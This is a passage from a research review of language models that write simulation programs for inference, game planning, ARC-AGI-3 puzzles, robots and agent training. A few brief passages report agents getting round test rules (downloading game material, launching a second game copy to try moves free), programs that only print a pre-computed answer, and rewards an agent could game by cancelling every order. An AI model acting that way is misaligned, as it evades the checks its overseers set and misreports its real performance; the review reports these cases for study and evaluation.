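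2. It describes in plain English which facts matter and how they are connected. For example, pulled muscles are rare, and they weaken a player in later matches.
3. Together with this description, it lists the variables and what each one depends on. The system generates eight pairs of descriptions and lists, has the language model score them and keeps the best.
4. The language model writes the program in WebPPL, another probabilistic programming language, and defines the missing functions. In one such program, a player has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in each match and afterwards pulls with 70% of their former strength. The only test at this stage is whether the program runs and returns answers.
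5. WebPPL answers the questions by rejection sampling.

The researchers compared the results with people's judgements of short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In one story, Peyton plays three matches, each with a different partner, and loses all of them. Each partner wins both of their matches without Peyton. Participants estimated how several athletes would rank in strength among 100 others and how much effort each had made in a particular match, and predicted the results of new matches. They gave five estimates per question so that they could express uncertainty.

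Three experiments supplied less and less of the necessary model. In the first, with 78 participants, the story explained how strength and effort determine the result. In the second, with 80, it named these factors but did not explain how they work. In the third, 20 people acted as sports commentators and added details that would change their own predictions, such as an injury or an energy drink. Another 20 then judged nine of the extended stories.

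Llama also answered the questions without a program, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. In all three experiments, the programs' average answers correlated well with people's averages, generally about as well as the averages of two random halves of the participants did with each other. Llama's answers without a program were further from people's overall, and the gap was largest in the third experiment. The gap was also larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although the two sports work in nearly the same way. Published studies have used the tug-of-war problems for years, so Llama may have learned typical answers to them. In biathlon, the two approaches did about equally well.

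Llama's direct answers tended to give too much weight to surprising results. In one canoe story, an athlete's teams repeatedly beat a rival's teams but lost to them once. People judged the rival weak, while Llama judged the rival especially strong. A program with explicit priors makes this mistake less likely. In the program for Ana and Ben, each win by Ana multiplies the odds that she is the stronger player by 0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25, and each loss divides them by 5.25. After three wins and one loss, the odds are still about 28 to 1 in Ana's favour.

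The comparison was not quite even. The prompts for writing programs contained complete examples from the other sports, with code that reflected the researchers' own view of how strength and effort combine, while Llama's direct answers relied only on the instructions written for participants. Some of the programs' advantage may therefore come from the examples. The programs also often resembled the examples too closely, and many failed to represent an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers supplied code for the order of events.

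These experiments measure agreement with people, who can be wrong, so they support the hypothesis that people reason with small causal models more directly than they support the claim that programs give more accurate answers. A related system, PRISM, extends the hypothesis to visible scenes. *Modeling Generalizable Physical Reasoning as Language-Guided Synthesis of Probabilistic Simulation Programs* reports that PRISM's generated programs matched people's judgements in four physical scenarios as well as models that researchers had written specifically for those scenarios did, and better than vision-language models did.

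### Do reasoning models still need the program?

Codex and Llama 3.1 70B are old models that were not trained to reason at length before answering. A current reasoning model might reach the same result without a program by working through the possible cases in text. Wong and colleagues expected leading reasoning models to do better on their sports questions, but also to write better programs. They left the comparison to later work.

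The strongest support for this objection comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tested whether language models update their beliefs correctly as evidence accumulates. It compares the probabilities q given by a language model with the exact posterior p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

The divergence is 0 if a language model's beliefs match the exact ones. If the exact probability that Ana is strong is 0.67 and the model's estimate is 0.9, the divergence is about 0.2. Without reasoning, the models' beliefs diverged widely from the exact ones after only a few pieces of evidence. In a twenty-questions task, the final accuracy of the weaker models fell to almost zero. With reasoning, modern models had a divergence close to 0 however much evidence they received, and their decisions were also much closer to those based on exact inference.

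The best language models are no longer bad at inference on small problems, which undermines one of the main arguments for a separate program. In the 2023 and 2025 systems, the language model supplied the knowledge and the program did the inference, because language models were bad at it. A program should still have an advantage when a calculation involves too many cases or steps to write out, such as the motion of thirty falling blocks. People can also inspect and edit a program.

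Such a test has an exact posterior because the possible hypotheses are well defined. In everyday questions, deciding what could have happened is often the harder part. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected 210 everyday inferences that are likely but not certain, and had 25 to 30 people judge how likely each one was. Eight reasoning models consistently failed to reproduce the spread of people's answers. A generated program would not necessarily do better, since a language model would have to choose its variables and probabilities. The difference from people also doesn't show that the models were wrong, because most such questions have no exact answer.

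Having a simulator does not guarantee correct answers to physical questions either. In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models access to 105 ready-made MuJoCo scenes through 26 tools for actions such as applying a force, reading a position or letting time pass. One task is to find out which of several balls is hollow by watching them roll. Another is to find the angle at which an object starts to slide by tilting a slope in stages.

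Overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 67%. Models scored up to 80% on simple single-concept questions, but most scored below 30% on harder single-concept tasks, in which each measurement depends on the last. Chan and colleagues found that the models failed mainly because they answered too early, explored inefficiently and didn't use the simulator's results consistently. They attribute these failures to poor experimental procedure rather than gaps in the models' knowledge of physics. In *Mind's Eye*, by contrast, the system ran one prepared simulation and gave the model the conclusion.

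The quality of the answer also depends on the form of the simulation's output. A simulation can return thousands of positions and velocities, from which a language model has to work out that one ball hit another. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) builds on the finding that language models reason better about events than about such raw numbers. Its system learns code that detects patterns in the simulation record, and gives the language model those patterns instead of the numbers. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explores using the programs in training instead, so that the language model needs no program when it answers.

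A fair test of the original proposal would give a current reasoning model the same open-ended questions with and without a program, and compare its answers with what happened. It would also have to check that the program helps produce the answer. A model asked to simulate Ana's match might calculate 0.67 in its reasoning and then write a program that just prints 0.67. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes an audit for this problem in puzzles whose solutions must satisfy several constraints. The auditor compares the model's earlier reasoning with its code, and distinguishes programs that only print an answer from those that compute it but hard-code some decisions from the reasoning.

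## Do agents act better with a simulation they have written?

A simulation helps an agent only if the agent chooses better actions with it than the same language model would choose without it. Writing one takes computing time, and a capable model may already choose well by reasoning in text. A 2025 study found that simulations gave a large advantage in board games. Studies from 2026 found a smaller advantage in puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover, and the strongest models now solve the public versions of those games with or without a simulation.

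### Known rules and deep search

Lehrach and colleagues made the comparison on ten two-player games. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, the rules of each game in plain English and recordings of five games of random play, and it wrote a simulation in Python.

The system turns every recorded move into unit tests, which check whether the program runs without an error and reproduces the next state, each player's observation, the rewards and the legal moves. Gemini revises the program until every test passes or it reaches the limit of 500 calls. The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to revise next, as WorldCoder does.

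In the five games where both players see everything, Gemini needed between 2 and 17 calls on average, and its programs passed at least 99.9% of the tests on new games. Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished program to play, running 1,000 simulations before each move. It usually judged the position at the end of a branch by playing ten random games from there. In two of the ten games it instead used a *value function*, a short program by Gemini that estimates how good a position is. The recordings don't contain correct values for positions, so the system ran a tournament between several candidate functions inside the generated game.

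### Guessing the hidden cards

In poker, a planner also has to consider what the opponent might hold. If the deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, a player with the king knows that the opponent has the jack or the queen. The planner starts each simulation from one of these two cases and averages the results over both, because the player must choose one move without knowing which case is real.

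After several bets and draws, the possible cases are harder to list. Gemini therefore writes a second program, an *inference function*, that takes one player's observations and actions and produces a possible history of the whole game, including the cards dealt and the opponent's moves. The system replays this history in the simulation and checks that it produces exactly the observations that player had.

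The test checks whether a history is possible, but not how likely it is. If the opponent bets heavily, the queen may be much more likely than the jack, yet a function that returns each half the time will pass. The researchers also tried a simpler function that guesses only the current hidden state. It can return a state that no legal sequence of moves would produce.

The table shows how the programs did on new games when the five recordings revealed all the cards afterwards.

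| Game | Transition accuracy | Guesses that fit what the player saw | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadranto (newly invented) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of War (newly invented) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

Gin rummy was the clear failure, and Lehrach and colleagues suspect its scoring was the cause. After one player ends the round, the opponent may add cards to that player's combinations, both count their leftover cards, and a special rule applies if the player who ended the round has the worse count. Five recordings of random play contain few examples of this scoring.

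In the harder *closed deck* setting, the recordings contain only what one player saw and did, so the system can no longer test whether the program predicts the hidden state correctly. Instead, it tests whether the observations can be recovered. The inference function turns them into a hidden history, and the simulation turns that history back into observations, which must match the originals. This is how neural networks called autoencoders work, with an encoder that turns data into a hidden code and a decoder that rebuilds the data from it, except that here both parts are Python code.

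The round trip also provides a minimum for the probability that the program assigns to the recording. If o stands for the observations and h for a history that reproduces them exactly, then

p(o) ≥ p(h)

because h is one of the ways in which o can come about. In the three-card game, the program deals the player the king and the opponent the queen with probability ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. The player sees a king with probability ⅓, since the opponent may also have the jack.

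An encoder and decoder could pass the test with a meaningless code, for instance one that just copies the observations. The written rules and the required interface make this less likely. The share of guesses that fit the observations still fell from 100% to 67% in new games of bargaining, and it fell to 10% in gin rummy, but it stayed above 95% in Leduc poker and Quadranto.

### Why the planner won

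Lehrach and colleagues report that when the recordings revealed the hidden cards, the planner using the generated program beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. Gemini chose its own moves, had the same rules and recordings, and could reason before each move. The researchers had invented four of the games for the study, so Gemini could not have memorized them. The planner did worse than Gemini in one of these, Hand of War, winning about a third of its matches and losing more than half.

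Many of the planner's victories came from illegal moves by Gemini. Neither player received a list of legal moves, and a player who tried an illegal one lost the match. Gemini lost all 200 backgammon matches this way, 189 of 200 matches in a generalized form of chess, and nearly every match of gin rummy. These results show that the program followed the rules better, which is useful, but they provide little evidence about the value of looking ahead. Connect Four provides better evidence. The planner won all 200 matches, and only three ended with an illegal move by Gemini. In a generalized form of tic-tac-toe, the planner won 91% of the matches without any forfeits.

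The generated programs' faults showed in matches against a planner that used the true rules. In gin rummy, the planner with the generated program forfeited 94% of these matches, so it had beaten Gemini mainly because Gemini broke the rules first. In backgammon, it lost more than 90% of them, although its program had passed 99.9% of the tests. The paper describes the two planners as similarly good in all five games without hidden information, but its detailed backgammon results contradict this.

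### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how efficiently an agent learns something new. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent has a few actions, such as moving in a direction or clicking on a cell, but is not told what they do or what the goal is. Each game has several levels, and later ones usually add new mechanics. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total.

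The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing the game for the first time. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, give the formula. If people needed h actions for a level and the agent needed a, the level scores

e = min(115, 100 × (h/a)²)

and an unfinished level scores 0. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25 points. The score for the game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted percentage of levels completed. Suppose an agent matches people on the first of three levels, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third. Its score is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25.

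This formula penalises every experiment in the game but not thinking, which should favour an agent that can try out moves in a simulation. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes such an agent. It wrote a simulation of the game in Python, checked it against all earlier observations, simplified it regularly and planned with it. A helper program carried out each plan step by step and stopped as soon as the screen differed from the prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 games and scored 58.1.

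Early versions of the test had loopholes. One agent apparently identified the game it was playing and downloaded material about it from the web. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without a penalty, so it no longer needed to write its own simulation. Rodionov discarded these results, blocked internet access and removed the names of the games from everything the agent could read.

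### Text notes against programs

The first agent combined several techniques, so its score could not show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated them in July. The study compares four variants of a simpler agent, each of which adds something to the one before:

- *Text notes*: the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
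- *Free-form program*: it also maintains a simulation and a planner, organized however it likes.
- *Simplification*: it also receives regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
- *Exact replay checks*: it also receives templates, a fixed set of functions to fill in, and programs that replay every recorded attempt. The simulation has to reproduce each recorded screen cell by cell.

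Each variant played the 25 public games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and effort | Text notes | Free-form program | Simplification | Exact replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
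| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The strength of the model mattered more than the variant. The average score across variants rose from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest, while the best and worst variants within any one setting differed by 5 to 14 points. Requiring a free-form program raised the score in one setting and lowered it in the other three. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, maintaining the program took effort away from solving the game.

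The variant with replay checks ranked first in every setting, but it used between 1.8 and 3.3 times as many tokens as text notes, weighted by cost. Its advantage may come partly from the templates and fixed functions, which the agent received together with the checks.

Each game was run only once, so small differences mean little. In one game, the variant with replay checks scored 4.8 at the highest GPT-5.5 setting, while the text variant scored 90.6. If the replay-check variant had matched the text variant in that game, its average over all 25 games would have been 3.4 points higher, a change twice as large as its lead over the runner-up.

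A follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol and an updated version of the agent compared only the first and last variants. At extra-high effort, the agent with replay checks completed all 183 levels and scored 99.0, while the agent with text notes left five levels unfinished and scored 92.3. At maximum effort, both completed every level. The agent with replay checks scored 98.8 and took 7,758 actions, while the agent with text notes scored 96.0 and took 10,111. People took 17,135. At maximum effort, the stronger model could thus complete every level without the simulation, although it used fewer actions with it.

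All four variants could run Python, so an agent with text notes could write a short search program, use it once and throw it away. The study therefore measures the benefit of having to maintain a simulation, but does not show how well an agent would do without any code. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data.

### Accurate simulations, worse play

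Lehmann and colleagues varied who maintained the simulation. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent scored 79.1 without a simulation, 85.4 when it could write one itself, 88.5 when it could ask a second agent to build one, and 83.1 when the system called in the second agent automatically after every wrong prediction.

Automatic repair produced the most accurate simulations. Before each move, they predicted the next screen correctly 88% of the time, compared with 14% and 16% for the other two arrangements. Yet the agent played worse with them. One reason is that the rules of movement do not reveal the goal. In a game with a gripper and blocks, the agent that could ask for a simulation got one that reproduced every observed step, but the agent never found out the goal. It guessed several goals from pictures on the screen, made a long plan for each, and used 314 actions without completing a level.

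A simulation can be very effective when the agent knows both the rules and the goal. In a game about copying a painted pattern, the agent's simulation had reproduced all 38 test steps before the agent began a new level. The agent used the simulation to find a 13-step solution, which worked in the game on the first try.

In November the researchers repeated the comparison with two newer models from OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2), running every combination three times. All four models averaged at least 98.7 with or without a simulation, so they differed only in the number of actions and the cost. The two GPT models wrote and used simulations when they had the choice, and needed 2% to 6% fewer actions than without one. The two Claude models hardly ever did so on their own. With automatic repair, they needed 6% to 14% fewer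 actions, but the runs cost roughly three times as much.

### Deciding what to try next

A simulation can contain only what the agent has discovered, so *OPINE-World* focuses on exploration. Its agent keeps three records of a game: notes in plain English, statistics on what each action did to each type of object, and a Python simulation. The agent can keep a vague suspicion in the notes, such as that colour may affect how a button works, until it has enough evidence to write a rule.

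The statistics tell the agent which experiments are worth an action. For each combination of object type, action and circumstances, the system calculates

priority = 1 − m / (n + 1)

where n is the number of observations and m is how often the most common result occurred. An action that the agent has never tried has a priority of 1. After nine identical results the priority is 0.1. If ten attempts produced two different results five times each, it is 0.55. The games contain no chance, so mixed results mean that the agent is overlooking something that makes a difference.

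With Claude Opus 4.8, the full system completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4. A reduced version without the statistics completed 12 and scored 58.2. In nine games where the two versions got different numbers of levels right, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Each version's simulation included nearly all the effects its agent had discovered (99.9% and 96.4%). The reduced system was almost as good at writing rules, so it fell behind because it discovered less about the games.

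The paper presents 78.4 as an improvement on a score of 1.5 for Opus 4.8 alone, which overstates what the simulation contributes. The 1.5 matches the model's result on a held-out set of games, and Lehmann and colleagues report a score of 4.8 on the public ones. In their own system, the same model scored 79.1 without a simulation, though at a higher reasoning effort. A searchable record of past moves and the ability to run code may therefore explain most of the improvement.

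### The held-out games

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps another 55 games semi-private for its official rankings. Lehmann and colleagues report results on these games, as of 22 November 2026, for two versions of the test. In the standard version, which gives the language model only a minimal interface, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2. In the second, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.4%.

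The second version adds memory, and its description mentions no tools for building a simulation. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test and 99.95% with memory. Rodionov, Lehmann and colleagues, and *OPINE-World* tested their agents only on the public games, so it is unknown whether their simulations would save actions on the held-out games.

### Why the simulation matters more in board games

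Gemini had the rules of the board games from the start. It could write a correct program for most of the games after a few calls, and all further computing went into search. Good play in Connect Four depends on the opponent's possible replies several moves ahead, and a planner can examine thousands of positions while a language model reasons through a handful.

Most of the work in ARC-AGI-3 is finding out the rules and the goal, which takes actions whether or not the agent writes a program. Once the agent understands a level, it often has little left to search. The shortest known solution to all 183 public levels takes 5,499 actions, about 30 per level, and the agent does not have to prepare for an opponent's replies. A capable model can often find such a plan by reasoning, or with a few lines of temporary code.

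The two comparisons also had different baselines. Gemini chose its moves in the board games without running code, while every agent in the ARC-AGI-3 studies by Rodionov and by Lehmann and colleagues could run code. An agent that can write a search program when it needs one has less to gain from a permanent simulation. Repeating the board-game study with a current model that can run code would show how much of the planner's advantage remains.

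### Robots that write their world before acting

A robot that has to put a bowl into a drawer knows its goal, but it has to work out the state of the world from camera images. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Code Worlds*, tested whether a small language model writes better robot programs if it first writes a model of the task. For each task, the model, Qwen3.8-Flash, writes three functions:

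s = σ(o), ŝ' = f(s, u), g(s)

The function σ turns an observation o into named facts, such as how many centimetres the drawer is open. The function f predicts how a movement u will change these facts, and g measures how far the robot is from its goal. The language model then writes the program that controls the robot, using these facts instead of raw image data. It can test the program in its own simulation before running it on the robot.

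On 80 tasks in LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated robot tasks, programs written directly from the image data succeeded 49.4% of the time. With the three functions, success rose to 78.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to the representation alone. But the functions also measure the scene, check each movement, allow rehearsal and give more informative reports of failures. Because the experiment adds all of these at once, it does not show how much the rehearsal contributes.

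A second addition raised success to 83.4%. For each step, the language model writes a prediction of what the robot should observe if the step has succeeded, and what it should observe after the most likely failure. These predictions are used to check the step, but a check can be wrong for the same reason as the program it checks. The researchers therefore caused failures on purpose during development, such as by dropping an object or pushing a drawer back. A check may influence the robot only after at least five test cases, and only if it was right in 90% of its "pass" verdicts or 80% of its "fail" verdicts. The standard for "pass" is stricter because a false alarm only makes the robot repeat a step, while a missed failure lets it carry on with a step undone.

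In one case, a check first counted a drawer as open if it was more than 5 centimetres out. In a test, a drawer that had slid back to 5.5 centimetres still passed, so the language model raised the limit to 10 centimetres. In a later trial, someone secretly pushed the drawer back in while the robot was carrying the bowl. The robot detected this, opened the drawer again and put the bowl inside. With the checks switched off, it left the bowl on top of the closed drawer.

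When the researchers undid a completed step like this in six tasks, the checks raised success from 11% to 29%. Thirteen of the 42 predictions qualified for use in reporting a failure, but only one would have qualified without the deliberate failures.

After further rounds of automatic improvement, success on the undisturbed tasks reached 89.4%. ASPIRE, a robot-programming agent that works without a written world model, reached 63.8% with the same small language model and its own rounds of improvement, and 98.8% with Claude Opus 5.5. As in ARC-AGI-3, a strong enough language model did not need the written world model, but developing a program for one task cost about $4 with the small model, compared with about $15 for ASPIRE with Opus 5.5.

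## Can generated simulations serve to train agents?

When a plan fails in the real environment, an agent that plans with a world model can correct the program and plan again. An agent that trains in a simulation may spend millions of steps there before it has to act in the real environment without the simulation. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the simulation. In the faulty kitchen program, for example, milk passes through a closed fridge door. Opening the fridge takes a step and earns no extra reward, so the agent would learn to leave it closed. It would earn the full reward in every practice round but never get any milk in a real kitchen.

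A wrong rule does less harm if the agent practises in many simulations with different faults. Suppose a language model writes ten simulated kitchens and two of them have the faulty door. Reaching straight for the milk works in two kitchens, while opening the fridge first works in all ten, so training favours opening the fridge. If all ten kitchens have the same fault, the agent learns the bad habit just as it would in one. Training can therefore tolerate errors that would mislead a planner, as long as the errors vary between simulations.

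### Games assembled from small parts

*FactorSim* (Sun, Harini et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to write eight simple computer games, including Pong and Flappy Bird, each from a description of about ten sentences. A language model that writes a whole game at once tends to ignore parts of the description. If it adds features one at a time, it has to reread a growing program and may change unrelated code. FactorSim limits what the model reads at each step.

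GPT-4 first splits the description into steps. For each step it names the state variables involved, and the system retrieves only the existing functions that use them. For example, if the step is to move a red dot to a new place whenever it hits the blue player, GPT-4 receives the positions of both and the code that places the red dot, but nothing about the green dots or drawing. It then writes up to three functions, one each for handling key presses, updating the state and drawing the result.

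The method relies on the fact that the transition function of such a game can be a product of small factors:

P(s' | s, a) = ∏ Pᵢ(s'ᵢ | s[Zᵢ], a)

Here s'ᵢ is the next value of variable i, and s[Zᵢ] stands for the few variables on which it depends.

Automated tests pressed keys and checked whether the game's state changed as described. Averaged over the eight games, GPT-4 passed 35% of the tests when it wrote the whole game at once, 46% when it worked step by step and repaired its errors, and 64% with FactorSim.

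Sun and colleagues then trained agents with PPO for ten million steps in ten generated versions of a game, and tested them in the original without further training. Agents trained in FactorSim's games did clearly better than those trained in games written by the other methods. The researchers attribute this partly to FactorSim's errors being spread over different parts of the games, while those of many other methods were concentrated in one part, such as the collision rules. Without FactorSim, Llama 3 repeatedly wrote nearly the same wrong game, perhaps because it had a fixed representation of how Pong or Flappy Bird works.

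The test conditions were favourable. Every method received the original controls, because a description of a bird flapping its wings does not specify whether a key press changes the bird's position, speed or acceleration. The researchers also removed games that did not run. For each agent, they reported the best of 20 saved versions, judged by its score in the original game, which somebody with only the generated games could not have done.

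### Invented shops and offices

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the idea to language models that act as agents in ordinary software, for example by changing an order in an online shop. The environment's state is a database, and the agent acts by calling *tools*, which are functions that read or change the database. Li and colleagues classify these environments as code world models.

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated 191 simulations in *EnvScaler*. Their pipeline starts from existing collections of tasks for language models. A language model infers what kind of system each suitable task belongs to, and the pipeline removes near-duplicates. The language model then plans each remaining system's variables, rules and tools, and writes the system as a Python class with one function per tool.

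Two more language models test each environment for 100 rounds. One calls the tools without seeing their code and includes calls that should fail, such as deleting a file that does not exist. The other reads the code and judges whether the result and the change in state are correct. The pipeline discards environments that score below 85%. Each environment costs about a dollar, and three quarters of that goes to this testing.

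The language model also writes starting data and about 7,000 matching tasks. It turns each task into a checklist of small functions that inspect the final state, and the agent's reward is the share of checks that pass. The agent can therefore earn the full reward by any route to the goal. But if a customer asks to cancel one order and the checklist covers only that order, an agent that cancels every order in the shop could also earn the full reward.

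Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, first imitated recordings of a larger model working in 140 of the environments, then practised by reinforcement learning in the other 51. Its score rose from 28.9 to 41.9 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of function calling; from 38.2 to 44.8 on Tau-Bench, which simulates customer service; and from 60.0 to 72.5 on ACEBench-Agent, another test of tool use. Some of this improvement may come from imitating the larger model, but reinforcement learning alone raised the three scores by 8.7, 4.1 and 3.1 points, so practice in the environments helped on its own. Reinforcement learning alone raised the scores of a model with 1.7 billion parameters by only 2.4, 0.6 and 0.3 points.

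In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 generate 1,000 environments, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. For each environment, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks that users might have, then a database to support them, sample data, and finally the tools. The average environment has almost 2,000 lines of code and cost about 57 cents.

The pipeline runs each part and returns any error message to GPT-5, up to five times. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the finished environments, it found bugs in 74 and judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete. But many of the bugs involved unusual inputs, and only about 4% of the attempts during training ran into an error. A website can be checked more thoroughly if it is modeled as a finite-state machine, because a program can then list and verify the routes through it. A system called AutoWebWorld does this, according to *Agentic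 Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey.

Wang and colleagues trained agents in 526 of their environments. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on the full BFCL test, on τ²-bench (a successor to Tau-Bench) and on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. The second row used the same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 made up the tools' replies itself.

| Training | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
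|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 as the simulator | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

On all three benchmarks, agents trained in the programs scored higher than agents trained in environments simulated by GPT-5, though by only two points on τ²-bench. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the consistency of code. They also suspect that EnvScaler did best on τ²-bench because its starting tasks may overlap with that benchmark.

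The gains are less general than the table suggests. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, where an agent has to keep track of a changing state, Agent World Model raised the score only from 43.9 to 45.0. EnvScaler also reached 45.0, a gain of about one point, whereas Song and colleagues had measured a gain of 13 points. The untrained model scored 28.9 in their evaluation and 43.9 in this one, a bigger difference than training made in either. τ²-bench is itself a simulation written by people, so success there is transfer from one simulation to another. On the real services of MCP-Universe, the scores correspond to about 20 completed tasks out of 179, compared with 12 before training.

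The training method mattered as much as the environments. Wang and colleagues normally trained the agent with only the latest few turns of an interaction visible, as they would be in use. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 64.5 on BFCL. When it trained in the same environments but saw the full history in both training and use, it scored 55.4, close to the untrained model's 54.9.

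### A head start from wrong physics

An agent can also train briefly on a generated program and then learn in the real environment, where experience can correct what the program got wrong. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ProDVI* on simulated robots learning to walk or run. GPT-5.5 received a description of what each robot observes and can do, analysed the motion in words, and wrote a program to predict the next observation.

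The researchers fed seven million random combinations of observation and action into the program. They trained part of a neural network to reproduce its answers. This part, the encoder, turns observations and actions into the internal features from which the agent later estimates its future reward. Because long training can make a network less able to learn, they then mixed the trained weights θ̄ equally with fresh random weights θ₀:

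θ = ½θ̄ + ½θ₀

From then on, the agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning in its target environment, and nobody used the program again.

The programs were poor simulations, and most would have been of little use to a planner. Across 100,000 recorded steps, the middle half of the prediction errors averaged 59% for the one-legged Hopper and 801% for HalfCheetah. Percentages exaggerate errors in values close to zero, but the absolute errors were often large too.

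The agents nevertheless learned faster. On Liu and colleagues' scale, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an established learning method. After 250,000 steps on five Gym tasks, agents with the head start averaged 1.33, compared with 1.05 for the same method without it. After a million steps, the scores were 1.85 and 1.78, with overlapping margins of error. Two more programs from separate requests to GPT-5.5 gave 1.19 and 1.24 after 250,000 steps, so the early gain was not limited to one unusually good program.

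A wrong program can still record which quantities affect which. In the spring simulation, the new position is x + hv. If a program sets h ten times too large, its predictions are useless, but it still links the change in position to the velocity. A network that learns from it can keep that link and correct its strength. To look for such knowledge, Liu and colleagues trained networks to predict the robots' real motion. Networks that had first learned from the programs usually made smaller errors than networks that started from scratch. For HalfCheetah the error was about 15% lower after 250,000 updates, but for some robots there was little or no difference.

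This supports the idea that the programs contain useful knowledge of the robots, but the comparison networks had no earlier training, and even training on any smooth function might help a little. Training other networks on the same programs with their variables shuffled would show how much of the benefit comes from GPT-5.5's knowledge of how bodies move.

### Faithful, or only consistent and varied?

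A simulation is faithful if it predicts what a particular system does, and consistent if it obeys its own rules from step to step. In a consistent simulation, an invented shop may have a returns policy that no real shop uses, but an order the agent cancels stays cancelled.

For training language models that use tools, the evidence favours consistent, varied environments over close copies of the target. Song and colleagues ranked their environments by how closely they resembled those in the BFCL test. Training on the most similar half and training on the least similar half improved scores by about the same amount. The number of environments mattered more, with scores rising fastest over the first 20 and more slowly after that. Wang and colleagues found that training in only ten environments severely harmed performance, while training in 100 improved it greatly and training in 526 improved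 it further.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a 2026 position paper, argues on similar grounds that agents need environments with different rules, not just more tasks under the same rules. In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) deliberately generated some worlds that contradict everyday knowledge, such as by making poison restore health. They began with 100 themes and kept 65 environments that ran, produced solvable levels and rewarded skill. To check the rewards, they had a weaker and a stronger language model play, and discarded environments where the weaker one consistently scored higher.

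Zhang and colleagues also found that variety makes learning harder. They tested methods that improve an agent by rewriting its instructions or code. Methods that added about 8 points in a set of six environments added only about 3 when they applied a single method across all 36 environments in the final collection.

Some gains that seem to come from training in varied simulations may come partly from the simulations' resemblance to the test. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, sorted more than 30,000 software functions into over 1,000 domains and wrote a database and code for each. After training on recordings from these environments, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 26.3 to 55.3 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. But the training ended with a stage in specific target domains, and the researchers noticed that their generated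 code for Tau-Bench's domains closely matched the official code. The model also improved, though by less, from 74.2 to 81.5, on a Chinese-language tool test that they consider unlike the training data.

A language model can train without a faithful copy because it reads a description of the tools in each new system. It mainly has to learn habits that work in many systems, such as looking up an order before changing it. The small networks that played Flappy Bird had no such description and had to learn how far one flap lifts the bird, so they learned the wrong timing if the game had the wrong value. Decisions about a particular hospital also need fidelity, which is why G-Sim calibrates its constants to data. Where real software is available, developers can avoid the problem by training agents in it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes environments built from real bug fixes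 on GitHub, which leave out the tests that reveal each bug so that the model cannot use them as a shortcut.

Variety does not prepare an agent for situations that are missing from every generated environment. EnvScaler's training data contained no tasks in which a necessary tool was missing. Imitating the recordings raised Qwen3-8B's score on ordinary multi-turn tasks from 32 to 47 but left its score on tasks with a missing tool at about 33. Agent World Model has no tasks that an agent ought to refuse, and its reward penalised refusals. After training there, the same model was worse at recognising when no available function fitted a request, and its score on that part of BFCL fell from 76.4 to 70.8.

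## What does a generated simulation reveal about what the model knows?

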